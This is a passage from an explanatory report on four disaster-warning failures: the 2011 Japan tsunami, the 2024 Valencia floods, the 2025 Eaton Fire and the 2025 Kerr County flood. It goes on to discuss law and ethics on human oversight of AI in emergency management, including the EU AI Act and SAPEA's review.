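A town that records its watchers' calls can learn from ordinary wet evenings, but most officials have only disasters to learn from. The fullest accounts of disasters come from the inquiries that follow them. This section covers four that were investigated in detail: Japan's 2011 tsunami, the 2024 Valencia floods, the 2025 Eaton Fire near Los Angeles, and the 2025 flood in Kerr County, Texas. For each, the questions are what the forecast or map showed, what people on the spot knew, who could act, when they acted, and where the process failed.

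None of these inquiries blames an AI model. Japan's tsunami forecasts came from stored physics simulations. In the other three places, officials used conventional forecasts, gauges, radar and alert software. An AI forecast would have to pass through the same offices before anyone evacuated.

### Japan, 2011: a forecast that was too low

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March. About three minutes later, Japan's weather agency issued its first tsunami warning, predicting waves of 6 metres in Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima. Gauges along the coast recorded 8 to 9 metres before the water damaged them or cut their connections, and marks near the gauge at Ofunato, in Iwate, showed that the sea had reached 16 metres. Around 20,000 people died or disappeared.

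The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains the error. To warn people within three minutes, the agency had simulated tsunamis in advance for earthquakes of many sizes and positions. After a real earthquake, software estimated its position and magnitude and picked the closest stored result. The quick magnitude estimate used only seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Above about magnitude 8, these waves hardly grow with the size of the earthquake, though longer-period waves do, so the estimate stops rising. The estimate was 7.9, but the true magnitude was 9.0, which means the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as estimated.

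The software's figure was wrong, but staff had no obvious reason to doubt it, because researchers had also wrongly expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area.

A slower method uses long seismic waves, but most of the instruments it needed could not measure shaking this strong. At about 3:10 p.m. a buoy 10 km off the city of Kamaishi recorded a rapid rise in sea level. Based on this reading, the agency raised its forecast at 3:14 to more than 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. At 3:30 it extended the forecast of more than 10 metres to Iwate, Fukushima and the coast further south. There were also pressure gauges on the seabed further out than the buoy, but the agency did not yet have a procedure for using them to update a warning.

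The Japan Meteorological Agency may have had better information sooner. Segawa, in *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*, reported that one of the agency's observatories had calculated a magnitude of 9.0 within ten minutes, and that nobody used the figure to revise the early warnings. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's explanation that it had no better magnitude at that stage because instruments had failed.

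The agency thinks the low forecasts may have led some people to believe that the seawalls would hold. It also announced the first small waves as they arrived, including one of 0.2 metres, and these announcements may have persuaded others to stop evacuating. Both effects are plausible, but the agency doesn't estimate how many people they affected. Even a forecast of 3 metres was in the highest warning category, so everyone who received the first warning already had good reason to leave.

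### Hazard maps and two groups of schools

A tsunami hazard map is also the output of a model. Planners assume a particular earthquake, calculate where the water would go and draw a line around that area. A school outside the line is safe from that tsunami, but a larger tsunami may still reach it.

Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, Miyagi, was outside the predicted tsunami flood zone. After the earthquake, the teachers kept the children in the school grounds for more than 40 minutes, although there was a hill behind the school, according to AFP's *Japan court upholds damages over student tsunami deaths* (2018). While they waited, the Japan Meteorological Agency upgraded its forecast. The tsunami killed 74 pupils and ten staff.

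The courts eventually found that the failure began before that afternoon. In 2016 a district court held the staff liable for failing to evacuate the children. But it found that they could not necessarily have foreseen the danger beforehand, because the map showed the school as safe, according to Jiji Press' *大川小遺族の勝訴確定*, a report on the families' final victory. In 2018 the Sendai High Court also found the city and prefecture negligent in their planning before the disaster, according to PreventionWeb's *Japan: High court ups damages for child deaths*. The Supreme Court let that ruling stand in October 2019. The ruling awarded about ¥1.44 billion to the families of 23 pupils and accepted that an updated contingency plan could have prevented the deaths, according to The Japan Times (2019). Japanese schools therefore cannot rely solely on a map that shows them as safe.

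In Kamaishi, further north in Iwate, an elementary school and a junior high school in the Unosumai district also stood outside the expected flood area. Their pupils ran to higher ground right after the shaking and climbed further when the first refuge looked unsafe. Nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived. Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher, had spent years teaching them not to trust the flood limits on the map and to leave without waiting for instructions.

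The contrast supports teaching children about a map's uncertainty along with the map itself. It also supports choosing a refuge in advance, since Okawa's staff had to settle on one while the children waited. But the evidence is limited to one famous success and one famous failure, in places with different terrain. Drills can also mislead people. In the same district of Kamaishi, more than 100 people died in a disaster-prevention centre that residents had used for drills, although it was not an official tsunami refuge.

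The problem remains after maps are updated, because each school has to turn its map into an evacuation route. *Operationalizing Updated Tsunami Hazard Assumptions in School Evacuation Planning* (Sakurai, Kumagai and colleagues, 2026) studies how Japanese teachers do this and the difficulties they meet.

### Warnings that assume the worst

Japan introduced a new warning system in March 2013. The first warning still goes out in about three minutes, but the software now checks for signs that the magnitude estimate is too low. If it finds any, the agency assumes the largest earthquake it considers possible in that area, describes the expected waves as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height, and compares them with those of 2011. Heights in metres follow after about 15 minutes, when the agency has better data. One of the new checks, applied to the 2011 records, gives a magnitude of 8.8 within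 140 seconds.

The agency makes its first forecast high because a power failure may stop a second warning from reaching people. It also rounds wave heights up, so a forecast of 6 metres now appears as 10 metres. While a serious warning is in force, it no longer publishes the heights of small early waves and reports only that it is "currently observing" them.

These changes make exaggerated warnings more likely and warnings that are too low less likely. That trade-off is reasonable when people can protect themselves by walking uphill, as they could on Simeulue, the Indonesian island where people flee after long earthquakes. The agency gives no figures on whether false alarms have made people less willing to leave. It has sent schools videos that encourage people to leave without waiting for a tsunami warning.

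### Valencia, 2024: the alert at 8:11 p.m.

Spain's weather agency, AEMET, issued a red warning, its highest level, on the morning of 29 October 2024. The floods that day killed about 230 people in the province of Valencia. Much of the water came from rain further inland, and it reached towns near the city where little rain was falling, so residents couldn't judge the danger by looking at the sky.

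At 8:11 p.m., the regional government sent a mobile phone alert advising people to avoid travelling. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports that Nuria Ruiz, the judge investigating the response, called the alert "notably late" and wrong in its content, since many victims died at home, in garages or in the street. A person in a ground-floor flat who followed the advice would have stayed where the water was about to arrive. Ruiz believes the deaths could have been avoided, although the property damage could not.

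Accounts differ on who knew about the rivers. The Poyo ravine, which is dry for most of the year, carried much of the flood. Crónica Económica reports that the judge asked the river authority for its flow data from 4:13 to 6:42 p.m. and asked how it had passed them on. The regional government has blamed national bodies for the outcome. The judge held that the river authority and AEMET had supplied enough information, and she called a conflicting Civil Guard report erroneous and incomplete, according to Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025).

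Officials in the emergency centre were worried about the Forata dam and overlooked the ravine. The channels that feed the ravine were overflowing from about 6 p.m., but overworked technicians did not tell their superiors, who were meeting in the next room. Senior officials learned of the flood only after 7 p.m., when the first images and phone calls from mayors arrived, according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*.

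The correction delayed the alert further, because officials had to enlarge the area it covered and agree on new wording. Particle.news' *Court Files Show Valencia Drafted Es-Alert at 18:37*, an automated digest of other outlets' reports, puts the first draft 94 minutes before the message went out. If that time is right, officials could have sent a short alert to the first area and a second one to the towns along the ravine.

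Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, is under investigation. According to Particle.news' *Pradas Appeals Ruling to Keep Valencia Flood Case Open*, her defence says that the region had no protocol for phone alerts and that staff were debating at about 7 p.m. whether a message could cause a stampede. If so, part of the failure dates from before the flood, when officials could have settled that question with less pressure.

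The judge's statements are findings in an open investigation, and no court has yet reached a verdict. *The role of Carlos Mazón on 10-29* (Ara, 2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 she was still answering a request from the defence of Carlos Mazón, the regional president at the time of the flood, to dismiss the case. A separate parliamentary inquiry was hearing witnesses in June, according to the record of Spain's lower house (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

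The region has since acted faster. On 28 September 2025 it sent a phone alert at 3:28 p.m., soon after AEMET's red warning and before the storm arrived, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025). This shows the region could send an early alert, but by then the memory of 2024 and a criminal case also gave officials more reason to act quickly.

### The Eaton Fire, 2025: a disputed telephone call

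The Eaton Fire started above Altadena, north-east of Los Angeles, on the evening of 7 January 2025, during a windstorm that forecasters had warned about. Residents in the east of the town received evacuation orders that evening, but those west of Lake Avenue didn't receive theirs until about 3:25 a.m. The first 17 deaths that officials confirmed were all in areas of west Altadena where orders came late, according to FireRescue1's *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response*.

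Los Angeles County hired a consulting firm, McChrystal Group, to review the alerts for this fire and the Palisades Fire, which started the same day. The firm blamed the delays on a shortage of resources and outdated alert policies, according to the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). PBS SoCal reports that wind grounded aircraft, including surveillance aircraft, almost as soon as the fire began. Commanders therefore depended more than usual on what crews on the ground told them.

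Field staff recalled advising the joint command, shortly before midnight, to evacuate the foothills from Altadena to La Cañada because of the wind. That would have been more than three hours before the evacuation order. Command staff didn't recall the advice, and whether it was given is the most contested point in the review.

A second investigation, by Citygate Associates, found text messages from that night. In an amendment to its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), McChrystal Group dates the call to 11:23 p.m. Texts at 11:30 and 11:32 asked for the evacuation of two zones "all along the foothill", both of which were already under evacuation orders. The texts did not mention Altadena or La Cañada. The wider advice may still have been given by telephone, but the texts make the field staff's account less certain.

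The review also notes that the fire was not moving west into those areas at the time. If the field staff did give the advice, they were forecasting from the wind and their experience, and commanders would have had to order people out before the fire turned towards them. A fast model of fire spread might have supported the same decision when no aircraft could fly, but only if commanders were willing to evacuate people based on a prediction.

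Two days after the fire began, Los Angeles County made the opposite mistake by sending an evacuation warning to phones across the county, which has about 10 million residents. The warning was meant only for people near another fire, the Kenneth Fire. The error was in where the message was sent, not in predicting the fire. LA County lists a congressional report on those alerts among the reviews that followed.

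### Kerr County, 2025: warnings in the night

The flood of 4 July 2025 killed at least 135 people in central Texas. That count includes 119 people in Kerr County, two of whom are still missing. Twenty-five campers, two counsellors and the co-executive director, Dick Eastland, died at Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls on the Guadalupe River.

Forecasters expected a flood, but a smaller one. In a flood watch issued at 1:18 p.m. on July 3, the National Weather Service predicted 1 to 3 inches of rain, with 5 to 7 inches in isolated places. The upper Guadalupe basin received about 10 to 15 inches, according to the Texas Legislature's *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026).

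At 1:14 a.m. the Weather Service issued a flash flood warning that set off phone alerts and named Hunt, the community about five miles downstream of the camp. The river at Hunt reached flood stage at about 3 a.m. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) gives a lead time of 106 minutes there, compared with the Weather Service's goal of 65. Kerrville, further downstream, had only 26 minutes. The Weather Service had issued a river flood warning for Kerrville at 3:33 a.m., but the system doesn't send that type of warning to phones. The Weather Service's parent agency objects that the 65-minute goal was meant for the average of all warnings, not for each one.

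The South Fork of the river has no gauge above Hunt, so from about 3:38 a.m. the forecasters telephoned the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office to find out what was happening upstream. The sheriff's office answered at 4:32 and the coordinator at 6:19. With no report from the ground by 4:03, the forecasters relied on radar and rain gauges to declare a flash flood emergency. Eastland's watch had recorded that it was under water at 3:51. The calls began nearly two and a half hours after the first phone alert and might have helped more if they had started earlier.

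Six of the local forecast office's 27 posts were vacant, including the one responsible for working with local officials. Staff, judging their own performance, told the inspector general that the vacancies hadn't affected their work that night. Senator Chuck Schumer, quoted by Scripps News, drew the opposite conclusion from the inspector general's report. The inspector general described what the agency did but didn't assess whether it was enough.

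### The county officials

In Texas, only local officials can order an evacuation. The county's plan required "increased readiness" after a flood watch and "high readiness" after a flash flood warning, which could include clearing low-lying areas. The state held a briefing on the morning of 3 July, and nobody from the county is known to have joined it. The emergency coordinator was at home ill and asleep, with no deputy on watch. The county judge, who heads the county's government and its emergency management, was at his lake house in another county. The sheriff had gone to bed not knowing that he should raise the readiness level.

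According to Kerr County Lead, a local news site, it is still unclear whether anyone else in the county's emergency services was following the forecasts that night. The state's liaison officer had tried to reach the coordinator that afternoon without knowing that he was off duty. The plan named the fire marshal as the coordinator's stand-in, but that alone did not ensure that anyone would wake the marshal.

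The county judge, Rob Kelly, said afterwards that "no one knew this kind of flood was coming", according to WBHM's *How good was the forecast?*. Nobody had forecast its size, but the river at Hunt had risen almost as high in July 1932, reaching 36.6 feet compared with 37.5 feet in 2025. The 1932 flood swept away at least three cabins at Camp Mystic. The campers were eating lunch when the water neared the dining hall, and the director sent them out through the back door and up a hill.

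### What the camp's director knew

Eastland knew the river better than most people. After a 1987 flood killed ten campers from another camp, he helped establish a regional system of rain gauges and flood alerts. He also sat on the board of the river authority. In 2017 he sent his family a video in which a meteorologist warned that three or four inches of rain at once could be "a real serious problem".

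He also had good information that night from the radar and his own rain gauge, which he stayed up to watch. At 1:45 a.m. he told his son Edward by radio that two inches of rain had fallen in an hour. They moved boats and equipment away from the river but saw no danger to the cabins. At about 2:30 two teenage counsellors ran through the storm, against instructions, to report water in their cabins. The men found that the water was running off the hill behind the cabins and told the counsellors to use towels. By then Eastland had measured more than four inches of rain.

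The men's explanation of the water was apparently correct, but it also reassured them about a separate danger. Edward may also have been reassured because he had never seen floodwater touch the cabins. He had seen the creek rise before and wasn't alarmed when it became impassable.

Shortly before 3 a.m. the guard at the gate radioed that water was coming through her house, and Eastland decided to start moving the girls. He moved them by vehicle, one cabin at a time, starting nearest the river. Nobody used the loudspeakers. At least 39 other adults were on that side of the creek, but they had no instructions to help, and many were asleep. On the third trip the water carried away Eastland's car, apparently with everyone from one cabin inside.

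The Texas Legislature's investigators concluded that there had been ample time between 1:14 and shortly after 3 a.m. to walk all the girls to higher ground. If Eastland had settled on a point at which the camp would stop sheltering and evacuate, only he could have known it. The written instructions were for campers to stay in their cabins, all of which they described as being on "high, safe locations". Two days before the flood, a state inspector had marked the camp's emergency plans as compliant, although they contained no procedure for evacuating in a flood.

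Here too, a flood map may have made people feel safer than they were. Starting in 2013, the federal emergency agency removed camp buildings from its official flood zone at the camp's request. That zone covers land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, or about 26% over 30 years, so a building just outside it can still face considerable risk. The investigators did not address the dispute over those decisions, and it is unclear how much the decisions influenced the camp's planning.

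Some people on the spot judged better with less information. The counsellors in one cabin at the foot of a hill gave up waiting for help, passed the girls out through a window and climbed the hill. In another cabin, the night watchman kept everyone inside, and they survived by floating on mattresses under a high ceiling. Once the water was deep, a rule of always leaving or always staying would have been wrong for one of those groups. At 1:14 a.m., walking uphill would have been safer for both.

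The state has since passed new safety laws for camps. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the laws do not address counsellors' inability to contact the camp's owners during the flood, which legislators have promised to deal with in the session that begins in January 2027.

### The four cases side by side

| | Japan | Valencia | Eaton Fire | Kerr County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast or map | Waves far too low at first; Okawa outside the mapped flood area | Red warning in the morning; river information disputed | Severe wind expected; no aircraft to follow the fire | Flood watch the day before; phone alert 106 minutes before flood stage at Hunt |
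| Knowledge on the spot | Long, strong shaking; a buoy offshore | Overflowing channels from about 6 p.m.; calls from mayors after 7 p.m. | Field staff recall advising a wider evacuation before midnight | Rain gauge at the camp; counsellors' reports; the 1932 flood |
| Who could act | School staff and residents | Regional emergency officials | Joint emergency command | County officials; camp directors |
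| When they acted | At Okawa, after more than 40 minutes | 8:11 p.m. | About 3:25 a.m. in west Altadena | At the camp, about 3 a.m. |
| Main failure | Magnitude estimate; school planning | Late alert with the wrong advice | Late order; the reason is partly disputed | No official on watch; no evacuation plan at the camp |

### Wrong forecasts and late decisions

One way to separate a model's errors from people's delays is to consider what would have happened if people had acted promptly on the same forecasts. At Camp Mystic, the girls would have had more than an hour and a half to make a walk of a few minutes. At Okawa, the wave height predicted in the first warning was much too low, but the warning left enough time to climb the hill. In Valencia, a red warning had been in force since the morning, and an alert sent when the channels overflowed would have reached phones about two hours earlier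 than the actual alert did.

If the forecasts had been perfect and nothing else had changed, the sleeping officials in Kerr County would still have slept through them. Eastland was awake and checking his phone, so a forecast of a record flood might have moved him to act an hour earlier. On Japan's coast, a correct tsunami height in the first warning would probably have saved people who trusted a seawall. In Valencia, a better rain forecast would have changed little, but a forecast of the flow in the ravine could have drawn attention away from the dam.

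Late decisions therefore seem to have done more harm than wrong forecasts in Valencia and Kerr County. Japan had serious failures of both kinds, and a wrong forecast could cause a late decision, because a forecast of 3 metres gave people a reason to stay. The Eaton Fire is harder to classify because the advice from the field is still disputed. Automatic triggers could have reduced the delay in Valencia, but in Kerr County an automatic alert reached phones at 1:14 a.m. and woke too few of the people who could have moved the children.

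Local knowledge also had mixed results in these cases. The buoy off Kamaishi and the mayors' calls corrected mistaken views of the situation. Eastland had decades of experience and his own gauge measurements, but still acted too late.

### What inquiries cannot count

Investigators choose cases because they ended badly, which distorts the lessons they draw. Suppose officials receive 100 flood warnings and fail to act on 80, and five of the floods kill people. Even if acting made no difference, about four of the five inquiries would find that officials had failed to act on a warning. To show that inaction caused the deaths, investigators would also need to know how often people died when officials did act.

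The Weather Service issues more than 4,000 flash flood warnings a year, and hardly any lead to an inquiry. No inquiry follows when an official waits for better information and is proved right, or overrules a mistaken model and spares a town a needless evacuation. Because inquiries count the delays people caused but not the false alarms they prevented, they make human judgement look worse than it is and automatic action look better.

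Some of the missing figures are available for Camp Mystic. According to the Texas Legislature, only two flash flood warnings during the summer camp season covered the camp between October 2007 and the start of July 2025. Walking the girls uphill every time would have meant two disturbed nights in nearly 18 summers. That strongly supports evacuating on the warning alone, without relying on hindsight. But in the summers from 2002 to 2007 there were 34 such warnings on 21 days, perhaps because the Weather Service then issued them for whole counties. Under the same rule, the camp would have evacuated three or four times each summer, and it might well have abandoned the rule.

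Kerr County had 19 summer camps in July 2025. The investigators examined one of them closely, so their report can't show whether the others had better plans, better-informed directors or higher ground. To compare the camps, investigators could ask when each one learned of the danger and when it moved its campers.

Inquiries also depend on who gives evidence and why. At Okawa the bereaved families collected much of the evidence themselves, and *Reconsideration of the Cause of the Accident Given in the Tsunami Judgment* (2020) credits evidence from the families and witnesses with revealing how the disaster had developed before the day it happened. Witnesses who face blame have reason to remember events in their own favour, and even honest witnesses forget things. Sixteen months after the fire in Altadena, two text messages changed the account of a telephone call, although McChrystal Group kept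 all its findings and recommendations. Recording such calls would make these disputes rarer.

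## Law and ethics on who should decide

Officials in Valencia had the power to send an alert but sent it too late, while earthquake alerts on the US West Coast go out without anyone's approval. Who should decide depends partly on the delays and errors each arrangement produces, but also on who has the right to make choices about other people's safety and who is accountable for the result.

### The case for human authority

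In a review for the European Commission, SAPEA argues that AI should support emergency decisions rather than make them, mainly because many of these decisions involve moral choices. Suppose the river town has one bus, and the road will flood before it can make a second trip. The bus can collect 12 frail people from the care home or 40 campers, who have a better chance of surviving without it. Software can estimate how many people each trip would save, but someone has to decide whether the number of lives matters more than a duty to those who can't help themselves. According to SAPEA, such values are hard to put into a formula, and AI can't take part in the democratic debate by which people settle conflicts between them.

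This is a good argument against letting a software company set the priorities, but a weaker one for leaving them to whoever is on duty during the storm, who has no time for a public debate either. The town council could hold that debate beforehand.

SAPEA also thinks people are better than AI at understanding local conditions and at rethinking a problem when nothing like it has happened before. The evidence on unprecedented events is mixed. Experience misled many people in Tacloban before Typhoon Haiyan, and AI ensembles have forecast record heat more accurately than a physics-based one. An unprecedented event is a reason to consult more than one source, but a person's judgment won't necessarily be more accurate than a model's forecast.

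Another of the review's arguments is that emergency work depends on trusting relationships, which software can't build. But people may need a person to deliver a warning more than they need a person to decide when to issue it. In Bihar, volunteers greatly increased trust in Google's flood alerts without deciding when to send them.

Finally, residents can question an official, vote out a mayor or take either to court. SAPEA's summary of the subject describes meaningful human control as people being ultimately in charge, and therefore responsible for the AI and for decisions made with it. This argument holds only to the extent that the person actually has control.

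### No evidence yet on how much control

SAPEA's support for human authority is largely a premise of its review rather than a finding. The preface lists "AI must support humans" among the positions the working group chose for the review. The group found research on suitable levels of control for weapons, automated vehicles and medicine, but none for different tasks in crisis management. It had less than six months, so it may have missed some studies. Still, the review is not evidence that requiring an official's approval improves flood alerts.

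*Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025) is a six-page statement that the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors issued with SAPEA's review. The recommendations listed with the review include keeping people at the centre of decisions and training staff to use both AI and other tools. Others are to make an inventory of the AI tools that national agencies may already be using, carry out a technical assessment of the risks, and routinely consider opportunity cost, which is what the same money and staff could have achieved elsewhere.

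The advisors want the assessment to compare AI with other options. That would help a town choose between a new flood model and two more river gauges, because testing the model alone can't show which is better.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It bans a few uses and places duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. The Act applies when people use a system's output in the EU, even if the developer is elsewhere. It exempts military and national security uses, so a government that treated a chemical attack as a security matter might be able to use AI without following these rules.

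Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which the AI system is in use" (INNOQ, *Article 14*). The person overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system, and must remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give that person the necessary training, authority and support.

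SAPEA states that Article 14 "explicitly prohibits" high-risk systems with a human out of the loop, but the article doesn't use that term. SAPEA is probably right that fully autonomous high-risk systems are prohibited, because a system that nobody could monitor or stop would breach the duty to allow effective oversight. The review also refers to "human-in-the-loop" requirements under the Act, which is a larger overstatement because Article 14 has no general rule that a person must approve each action.

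*Article 14* does require approval in one case. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule does not cover ambulances, so a dispatch centre could let software assign crews while a trained person watches and steps in when necessary, as long as that oversight is effective.

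### Whether a weather model is high-risk

A weather model is usually not high-risk under the Act. The entry for emergency services covers AI systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, decide which calls they answer first, or sort emergency patients by urgency. SAPEA notes that the list does not include early-warning or risk-prediction tools unless they directly affect dispatch or involve public benefits and services. What matters is the system's intended use, so the same technology can fall on either side of the line:

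| System | Likely status under the Act |
|---|---|
| AI model that forecasts rain or river levels | Not high-risk by itself |
| AI system that ranks emergency calls during a flood | High-risk |
| AI damage map that gives managers a general picture | Probably not high-risk |
| The same map, supplied to decide where ambulances go first | Probably high-risk |
| Siren that sounds when a gauge passes a fixed level | Probably not an AI system at all |

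The review is inconsistent about when the high-risk requirements apply. It says that a company that supplied AI forecasts and damage assessments during Germany's 2021 floods would now have to meet them. But its own summary of the list suggests that they would apply only if the company's output directly affected dispatch or another listed use. This narrower reading fits the legal text better.

As a result, the Act regulates the software that dispatches fire engines more strictly than a city's flood forecast, even though a mistake in the forecast could harm far more people. The Act's oversight rules probably don't apply to the fixed-level siren, the most automatic system in the table.

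None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

European data protection law gives people some protection against decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect them. If an algorithm refuses a family aid, the family could ask for a person to review the decision. But SAPEA points out that the law may not cover people outside the EU, even when the EU pays for the aid.

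### Local knowledge in international policy

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which UN member states adopted in 2015, calls on governments to use traditional, Indigenous and local knowledge to complement scientific knowledge when they assess risks and make plans. It also states that Indigenous peoples can contribute to early warning and that local authorities and communities should receive resources and decision-making responsibilities "as appropriate".

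The framework gives a community good grounds to ask for a part in planning. It doesn't cover what an official should do when a resident's report conflicts with a gauge reading, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives governments wide discretion. The framework is also voluntary, and it has no rules for AI weather models because states agreed to it years before those models came into daily use.

The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, has long held that national weather services should be the authoritative source of official weather warnings. Under that principle, a weather service could adopt an AI model without giving the model's developer the power to issue official warnings. The principle does not settle how much a forecaster should change the model's output, or who orders an evacuation.

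### When approval is only a formality

An official may have the right to overrule an AI system but be unable to tell when it is wrong. In experiments, people accepted many of an AI system's errors, especially when they had little time. To counter this, the AI Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on the developer does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a warning in the manual won't do much to help an officer handling 40 alerts alone. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports the concern that people may judge an AI system's decisions poorly, partly because it is not always clear how the system reached them.

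Medical research cited by SAPEA found that people with less relevant experience agreed with AI suggestions faster and more often. During the Covid-19 pandemic, UK health workers said that the backlog had forced them to drop their doubts about AI tools, and staff shortages brought in clinicians without enough experience. In a major flood, relief staff who know neither the software nor the river could likewise end up running the town's system.

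An official can check a model's result better when she has evidence of her own than when she sees only the result on a screen. In Poland and Ukraine, phone apps required people in quarantine to prove they were at home by sending a photograph of themselves with their location. Ukraine's app gave them 15 minutes. SAPEA reports that technical faults led to false reports of violations, which triggered visits in person. The visits undermined the promise that the apps would save money, but they allowed officers to see for themselves whether the person was home.

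Approval also takes time, even when the official is well informed, and an earthquake alert can't wait even a few seconds for it. The review accepts that oversight can be hard to carry out under pressure and may require more staff.

### Blame without control

Someone who approves advice she can't assess may still be blamed for it. Suppose a model gives a district a 2% chance of flooding, the duty officer sends no warning, and ten people die. She is easy to identify as the person who made the decision, but it may be much harder to identify who chose the training data, bought the system or left her alone on the night shift. If the inquiry blames only her, her employer and the software company have less reason to fix their own part in the failure. SAPEA suggests using audit trails and contract terms to hold several organisations accountable at once.

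Fear of blame can also keep an officer from weighing the danger to residents against the harm of moving them. She might follow the model because that is easier to defend, or evacuate the district because a false alarm is unlikely to put her on trial.

Responsibility for a forecast can be confused with responsibility for acting on it even without AI. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over what they had told the public about the risk. An appeal court later cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence. SAPEA uses the case to argue for separating uncertain forecasts from the rules for acting on them. A scientist can reasonably answer for whether a risk estimate of 2% was sound, but someone with public authority should answer for whether that risk justifies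 evacuating a district, because that decision involves weighing costs and dangers.

### Setting the rules in advance

SAPEA recommends that people settle thresholds, priorities and the weight of different losses before a crisis, and keep them independent of the forecasting tool. If the river town bought a new model, the town's threshold would stay at 30% until the council changed it. The council could debate the threshold in public and publish its reasons. Software could then apply the threshold within seconds, and the council would still be accountable for it.

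Setting rules beforehand answers much of the moral objection to automatic action, but it doesn't protect the town from a wrong rule. Malawi's drought insurance assumed the wrong variety of maize, and nobody had agreed beforehand how to correct it. Rules set beforehand also wouldn't be enough for a high-risk system under the AI Act, since Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. Someone must still be able to notice that the rule no longer fits and step in.

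Software can also help people check the assumptions behind a plan. After Nepal's 2015 earthquake, the relief organisation Rescue Global used an experimental system called ORCHID to draft its plans. Staff revised the drafts, and the software then checked whether their assumptions still held. SAPEA reports that the system helped save lives, but gives no figures. In Malawi, a similar program might have compared each season's seed sales with the maize variety assumed in the insurance model, if someone had collected the sales data.

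### Letting local officials escalate

A country could allow local officials to raise an alert without waiting for a higher authority, but not to cancel one. Under that rule, the mayor of a town beside Valencia's Poyo ravine could have warned her residents when she saw the water. This power would fit the Sendai Framework's call to give local authorities more responsibility.

If many people held this power, they could issue too many alerts, as the calculation for ten watchers showed. Each mayor's alert should therefore reach only her own area, which would also limit the damage from a mistake like Los Angeles County's countywide warning. The regional centre could be required to confirm or end each alert within a fixed time, so that a mistaken one does not stay in force all night.

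Kerr County's officials already had the power to order an evacuation, but none of them was on watch to use it. A legal power to escalate would also need a duty rota, and perhaps software that phones each person on a list until someone answers.

### Recording decisions

SAPEA also recommends clear criteria for overriding a system and a log that others can trace. The log could settle disputes like the one over the telephone call in Altadena. If kept for several seasons, it could also show whether an officer's overrides prevented more errors than they caused.

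If officers have to log a reason only when they overrule the model, agreeing with it becomes the easier choice at the end of a long shift. The town should ask for the same short record whether they follow the model or overrule it: the model's figure, any other evidence, the action and the time. Officers could record this by voice in a few seconds.

A log kept for learning can also become evidence in court. An officer who expects this may leave out her doubts, though her colleagues could often learn the most from them. The town could reduce the problem by reviewing routine decisions as well as disasters, so that a request for the log does not automatically mean somebody is in trouble.

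### Practising without the AI

An official who has forgotten how to make a forecast can't sensibly overrule one. SAPEA warns that heavy reliance on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may weaken critical thinking and awareness of a developing situation. It adds that people who routinely leave hard moral choices to these systems could become worse at making them. Most of the research it cites on this loss of skill isn't about emergency staff, so it is unclear how quickly a flood officer would lose these skills or how much practice would preserve them.

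The AI Act's stop button is a more immediate reason to practise working without AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that an overseer should be able to halt a system in a safe state. A dispatch centre can safely switch off its software only if the staff can rank calls themselves. Training them on non-AI tools, as the Chief Scientific Advisors recommend, would prepare them for this.

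Exercises could also test whether the training works. Staff might handle one set of simulated calls with the system, another without it, and a third in which it gives some wrong advice. The stop button offers little protection if staff can't manage calls without the system, and their approval is a weak safeguard if they follow the wrong advice.

### What emergency offices can manage

These safeguards all need staff, and many emergency offices have few. In RAND's *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), researchers Jessica Jensen and Glen Woodbury discuss their study of AI products for US emergency management. They expected to find perhaps dozens of products and found 1,179. Woodbury says the managers' basic problem is that demand is growing faster than their capacity. Managers want help turning large numbers of reports, images and requests into a clear picture of who needs what.

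Most products supply only a small part of that picture, so an office has to buy several and connect them, which the researchers call a "stacking problem". They also found many more products for responding to disasters than for preparing for them. An office therefore has less software to choose from at the stage when it could be setting thresholds, surveying culverts and registering people who need help to leave.

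Woodbury wants AI to give managers more capacity while preserving human judgement. In his example of a fast-moving wildfire, software combines weather, traffic and camera data to flag a problem with the evacuation, and the manager decides what to do. But the manager also needs to know whether the software works well. Most of the products require technical expertise to set up or run, which small offices often lack. The team couldn't establish reliable prices, and many products work only if the office also has another product.

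Nearly all of these products also need a steady internet connection, which a storm may cut when the office needs the software most. A town that depends on such a product needs a way to work without it, whatever the law requires.

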